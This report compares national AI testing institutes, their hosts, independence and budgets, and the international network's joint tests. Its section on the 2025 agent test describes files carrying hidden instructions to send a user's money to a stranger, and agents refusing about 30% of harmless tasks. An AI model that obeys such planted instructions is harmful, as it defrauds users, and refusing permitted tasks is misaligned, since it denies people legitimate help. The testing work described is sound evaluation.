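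Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in about April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the centre with him. This helps to explain how the White House could give the centre orders. Cairncross was apparently already one of its managers when he told it in June to stop publishing. Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick a copy.

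In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

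Some people hope this will bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered findings, but the order to stop publishing makes the fear reasonable. Britain's institute moved to the centre of government in the same year and kept publishing, including about its own accident, so closeness to the head of government can't by itself explain why the American centre stopped. No law protected either institute's right to publish, so the decision was up to politicians in both countries.

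### Three technical hosts in Asia

Japan, Korea and Singapore also put their institutes in technical organisations, although these differ a good deal from NIST. The strengths and weaknesses in the table are mostly inferences from what each host does.

| Body | Host | Main strength | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | NIST, a standards agency | Measurement and contacts with industry | Little money or secret information |
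| Japan's institute | IPA, a technical agency | Practical guidance for companies | Little research of its own |
| Korea's institute | ETRI, a research institute | Engineers and laboratories | The host also develops AI |
| Singapore's institute | A centre at Nanyang Technological University | Academic research and freedom to publish | Handling secret material |
| France's INESIA | None; it joins four existing bodies | Security, measurement and research together | Few people who work only for it |
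| India's institute | A hub in the IT ministry, with universities as spokes | Many research groups | Access to unreleased models |

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) hosts Japan's AI institute. The agency is legally separate from the economy ministry, but the minister sets its goals for several years at a time. The IPA also runs national computing examinations and helps companies with cybersecurity. Other ministries take part in the institute through a joint committee, so the institute can draw on their knowledge.

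The institute's work reflects its host's experience. Japan AISI has published criteria for judging how well an organisation would respond to an AI incident, based on the assumption that incidents will happen. The criteria also cover whether staff can see what an AI system is doing and whether they can contain it, which ordinary computer security guidance does not address well enough for AI. If an AI agent at an online shop starts paying refunds to the wrong customers, and staff cannot tell which agent is responsible or isolate it, they may have to shut down the whole payment system. An agency that already advises companies about such incidents is well placed to write this guidance, and can do so without access to an unreleased model.

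Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. The first director, Kim Myung-joo, was a professor of information security. ETRI can lend the institute engineers and equipment that a new body would need years to gather. But ETRI also develops AI, so the institute may have to test technology that its ETRI colleagues helped build. The science ministry, which enforces Korea's AI law, funds ETRI's work, so placing the institute there does little to separate it from the regulator.

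Singapore's centre at Nanyang Technological University had researched digital trust for two years before the government made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Academics there can publish and work with foreign universities more easily than civil servants can. The state media and communications authority supplies what a university lacks, such as official contacts with other governments, and it organised the exercise on cultural bias in nine Asian countries. The arrangement is much better suited to open research than it would be to a secret test of a model's ability to make weapons, because an unreleased model is difficult to protect from theft on a university campus.

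None of these designs has faced a public test like the one US CAISI went through in 2026. ETRI and the university have their own purposes and reputations, which might make them harder to silence. But all three depend on government money, and a minister who disliked a finding could give the next project to someone else.

### Networks in France and India

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in January 2025 without creating a new legal body. It brings together four organisations: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that helps regulators examine digital platforms. Two offices steer it: one that coordinates defence and security for the prime minister, and one in the economy ministry that promotes business.

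To test whether a new model could attack a hospital, for example, ANSSI could describe how real attackers get into hospitals and Inria could study how the model plans its steps. LNE could then check that the test gives the same result when repeated. With this arrangement, France did not have to build a laboratory or compete with its own agencies for staff, and ANSSI already handles secret information.

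But each organisation keeps its own employees, budget and priorities. If a serious cyberattack hits a French ministry in the week of the test, ANSSI will presumably deal with the attack first. The two steering offices may also disagree about publishing a bad result for a French AI company, since one is responsible for security and the other for business. France at least gave the organisations a common steering group from the start. In the United States, the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and NIST were still arguing about their roles after Trump had signed the order.

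India's institute, also announced in January 2025, uses a "hub-and-spoke" design. The hub is in the IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission, and the spokes are mainly universities doing research projects. The ministry had chosen eight projects in October 2024, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur on making models forget particular information, and others on reducing bias and auditing algorithms. The design is closer to Canada's grants than to France's network, because the spokes are mostly ministry-funded researchers, whereas INESIA's members are state bodies with permanent duties.

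The design suits a large country that has many universities and several languages and doesn't need to be the first to test every American model. Araujo and colleagues noted that people working on AI in India were thinking mainly about health, education and agriculture, while accepting that safety mattered. A university that works with local hospitals may notice failures there that a central laboratory would never look for. If it finds something urgent, such as a model that helps people write malware, it can tell the hub, whose ministry also oversees India's computer emergency team. But a professor with a project grant has no particular right to access an unreleased model, and a hub with few testers of its own would struggle to check the professor's result quickly.

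### A body with its own law and budget

The treatment of US CAISI strengthens the case for an arm's-length body, but few current proposals would create one. Peter Kyle planned one for Britain before his bill lapsed, and the Tony Blair Institute still wants UK AISI to be an independent technical body. The US House science committee's bill would put US CAISI into law but leave it inside NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory in the Commerce Department alongside a stronger US CAISI. The laboratory would support exports and American leadership, so it would add scientists without adding much independence.

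Besides protecting publication, a law could give the institute's director a fixed term. It could let the institute set its own pay and receive several years' funding at once. It could also let the institute sign confidentiality agreements with developers in its own name, so that the agreements would survive when ministers reorganised their departments.

An AI testing body could work much like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes but cannot issue orders. Congress created the board inside the transport department in 1967, then made it fully independent with a 1974 law so that it could criticise the department freely. It has a legal right to evidence and publishes its findings, but regulators decide whether to adopt its recommendations.

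A similar law might have stopped Cairncross from halting US CAISI's reports by instruction, but it would not have stopped the president from giving the NSA the leading role or made developers submit their models to the centre. It would also have given the director little protection from dismissal. Trump dismissed the transport board's vice-chair in 2025, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has since confirmed that presidents can do this.

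Ministers might also pay less attention to an institute outside their departments. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which has produced the official economic forecasts since 2010, avoids some of this because it has a legal right to the government information it needs. Ministers show it their tax and spending plans in confidence, and it publishes its own judgement of them. But ministers have to deal with it before every Budget, whereas a prime minister would not have to consult an AI institute before announcing a new policy.

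The budget office has also shown the risk of giving secrets to a small body that runs its own systems. In November 2025 its full forecast became available on its website before the chancellor began her Budget speech. This embarrassed the government and briefly moved markets, and the office's chair resigned within a week. An AI institute that accidentally published a working attack method could do more lasting damage.

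Access to intelligence would be the hardest thing to guarantee by law. An intelligence agency may refuse to share a warning that could expose its source, whereas a finance ministry can hand over its spending figures fairly easily. An independent institute would probably need some of the agency's officers on its staff, working in secure rooms. It could also keep a seat on its board for a senior intelligence official, as the British taskforce did in 2023.

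## Does every country need every function?

Germany is making these choices now. In June 2026 its National Security Council decided to create an AI Security Institute, and Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, thinks the city matters much less than the institute's mandate, its relations with other agencies and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. Germany could also ask how much of the work it needs to do itself, since the EU AI Office already supervises frontier developers for every member state and Britain tests many of the same models.

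### Developers, markets and specialists

A government that hosts frontier developers can influence them before a model exists, and it has the most to lose if their secrets leak. Sources differ on which countries count as hosts. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, includes Britain, while *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts only two jurisdictions, evidently the United States and China. The narrower count fits the access dispute of September 2026 better, because Britain had less influence over American companies than the White House did.

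A large market gives a government a different kind of influence. If a country brings a developer $50 million a year in profit and its rules cost $5 million to follow, the developer will probably stay. If the country brings in only $3 million, the developer may leave, and the regulator will lose its influence over that developer.

Skilled staff can partly make up for lacking both. Some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it came first. But few institutes can afford a team like Britain's. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, put most institutes' budgets at around $10 million a year and the more established institutes at 20 to 30 staff. A team that size can do one or two jobs well.

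### The international network

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, explain the risks of advanced systems and suggest solutions.

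In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They dropped "safety" from the name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. The network now focuses on how to measure AI systems, so that governments can compare results from different countries.

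NAAIMES's first full guide, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), covers automated tests of language models. Members completed it around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide is meant for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs.

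### Three institutes, one model, three scores

The network's first joint test showed why it needed such a guide. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores of 96.4% for the American institute, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for the Singaporean. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way each team's software picked out the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

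The gap was wider on a reading test, though nobody had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, where the team had spent time improving its instructions and had the model reason step by step. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. If a law had set a threshold of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

### The 2025 test of AI agents

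All nine members other than the United States took part in the third exercise, which the network published in July 2025 alongside a meeting in Vancouver. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the network's largest to date. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers two sets of tests on AI agents.

Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of private information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group the request was unclear, such as one to email a person who shared a name with someone else. The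 agents used simulated tools.

Singapore ran the main tests, and six other countries translated the tasks and marked the results in their languages. Kenya also wrote ten new fraud tasks. Two further models marked the results too, so that the testers could see how closely automatic marking matched human marking.

One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. The agents did slightly better in English overall, but only one of the two had this advantage. In the network's earlier test of chatbots, two different models gave acceptable answers to about 85% and 74% of prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*).

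These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks.

The judges were a bigger problem. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. When the agent's task was to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges classified the request as harmless.

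Human markers also sometimes disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. In the earlier chatbot exercise, a French marker thought an answer about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, while an English marker found a similar answer too vague. Canada's team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada. Still, Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers.

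Britain led the second set of tests, on hacking. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 challenges, with ten attempts at each, and Canada, Kenya and Korea helped to analyse the results. Some of the software came from US CAISI, although the United States did not take part. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and its later test of Mythos Preview confirmed the warning.

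The hacking tests also contained faults. The instructions for one challenge referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and four of one model's ten attempts failed as a result. Seah and colleagues found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The scores therefore probably understated both models' abilities.

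### Proposals for sharing out the work

Araujo and colleagues expected diminishing returns as more institutes worked on the same problems, and suggested that each specialise in what matters most to its country. CSIS recommended that members consider using their comparative advantages, but thought 2024 was too early to assign roles. The American, British and Singaporean institutes could do more of the work, while newer members such as Kenya and Australia could make narrower contributions.

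CSIS also wanted members' influence to match their contributions. It hoped the United States would earn leadership of the network, reasoning that the network's practices would mostly affect American companies.

Participants in the Oxford Martin workshop summarised by Ziosi and colleagues suggested that institutes could also coordinate outside testers, and that a network could organise the work between members. They also raised the idea of regional institutes. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) say this idea is attractive because it could be wasteful for every country to build an institute just to join the network. They would give full votes to countries with established institutes and let others join working groups.

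These ideas suggest a network in which a few members test frontier models before release and others test models in particular languages or for particular uses. The rest could write standards or fund research.

Countries have divided some of the work without a formal plan. Singapore has led on languages and Britain on hacking. In 2026 Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada's about what evaluators should publish, and France's about what to test first when time and computing are short. Leadership went to Britain, which had contributed a lot.

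Other proposals have made less progress. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026. The EU AI Office is the closest equivalent to a regional institute, but Germany is creating a national one. One likely reason is that EU law leaves national security to member states.

### The risks of relying on other countries

The most useful results are often the hardest to share. Thurnherr thinks Britain and the United States should freely give the network their testing software, evaluation standards and definitions of an incident. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and results for models already released. By default they should withhold pre-release results and access to the models. Companies might stop cooperating if their secrets spread, and a method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities would also help criminals.

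A country that leaves frontier testing to others would therefore often get the results late. Thurnherr allows for sharing more with particular allies, as Britain and Canada do through Five Eyes, but only four of the network's ten members belong to it. Kenya, which does not, can help write the tests and still be among the last to receive secret results.

Specialisation also makes access easier to cut off. If the other members had depended on British pre-release tests in September 2026, one request from the White House would have interrupted testing for all of them. A second means of access, such as the EU's legal right to demand a model, makes the arrangement more resilient, even if both depend on the same few companies.

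Countries also need some expertise to use what they receive. Somebody had to read the hacking transcripts to find the misnamed file, and a ministry without technical staff would have had no reason to look. Thurnherr adds that avoiding all duplication could leave everyone relying on the same flawed research. The first joint test supports this, because Singapore found its error only after two other teams had run the same test. It makes sense to divide the work of inventing tests, but several countries should be able to repeat them.

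### Three invented countries

Suppose Aldova is a mid-sized country with no frontier developer and $10 million a year to spend. Brenia has a law like the EU's and a market that AI companies badly want to sell in. Corland hosts several leading developers. The figures below are rough estimates, based on an assumed cost of $200,000 a year for each employee of the Aldovan and Brenian bodies, slightly more than the British salary cap. The other costs come from real institutes.

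| Country | Functions | Staff | Yearly cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldova | Tests in its own language, checks on foreign results, standards work, small grants | 25 | $10m | Early warning, and any hold over developers |
| Brenia | Regulator with its own testers; standards | 180 | $50m | Some candour from companies, and perhaps some products |
| Corland | Pre-release tests, research, measurement, a small enforcement office | 165 | $106m | Work on everyday harms, and some trust abroad |

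Aldova would spend $5 million on its 25 staff and $2 million on translators, markers and local experts such as doctors. Another $1.5 million would pay for about 20 grants the size of Canada's smallest. Computing would cost $1 million, enough for more than 20,000 full-length hacking runs at the price UK AISI paid using GLM-5.2. The last $500,000 would cover standards meetings and staff exchanges. About eight of the staff should spend their time repeating other countries' tests on open models, so that Aldova learns whose reports to trust. A small copy of UK AISI would be a worse use of the money, because developers would have little reason to give it their time.

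Brenia's staff numbers are based on the EU AI Office's. Salaries would cost $36 million, outside testers about $4 million, and computing and secure offices perhaps $10 million. Brenia can demand documents and models, but companies may send only what the law requires and launch some products late or not at all. Brenia would leave most basic research to others.

Corland can reach models earliest, so it needs the most expensive body. A British-sized institute, with 100 technical staff, would cost $88 million. A measurement team of 25, with the same budget as US CAISI, would add $10 million, and a separate office of 40 people, with the power to pause a release, another $8 million. The United States, which hosts most of the leading Western developers, spends far less on its civilian centre and leaves classified tests to the NSA. Corland's testers would have little time to examine chatbots that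 harm teenagers, so its ordinary regulators would have to deal with those. Foreign governments would also wonder whether Corland was going easy on its own companies.

Suppose a Corland company finishes a new model. Corland's testers find that it is good at hacking, the company strengthens its filters, and Corland sends its allies a general warning. On release day, Aldova's team discovers that the filters miss a third of dangerous requests in Aldovan. The company has little reason to hurry for such a small market, so Aldova sends its prompts and transcripts to Brenia, which repeats the test and orders a fix. If Corland's government had forbidden its testers to share anything, Aldova would not have received the warning, but it could still have found the fault and Brenia could still have ordered the fix.
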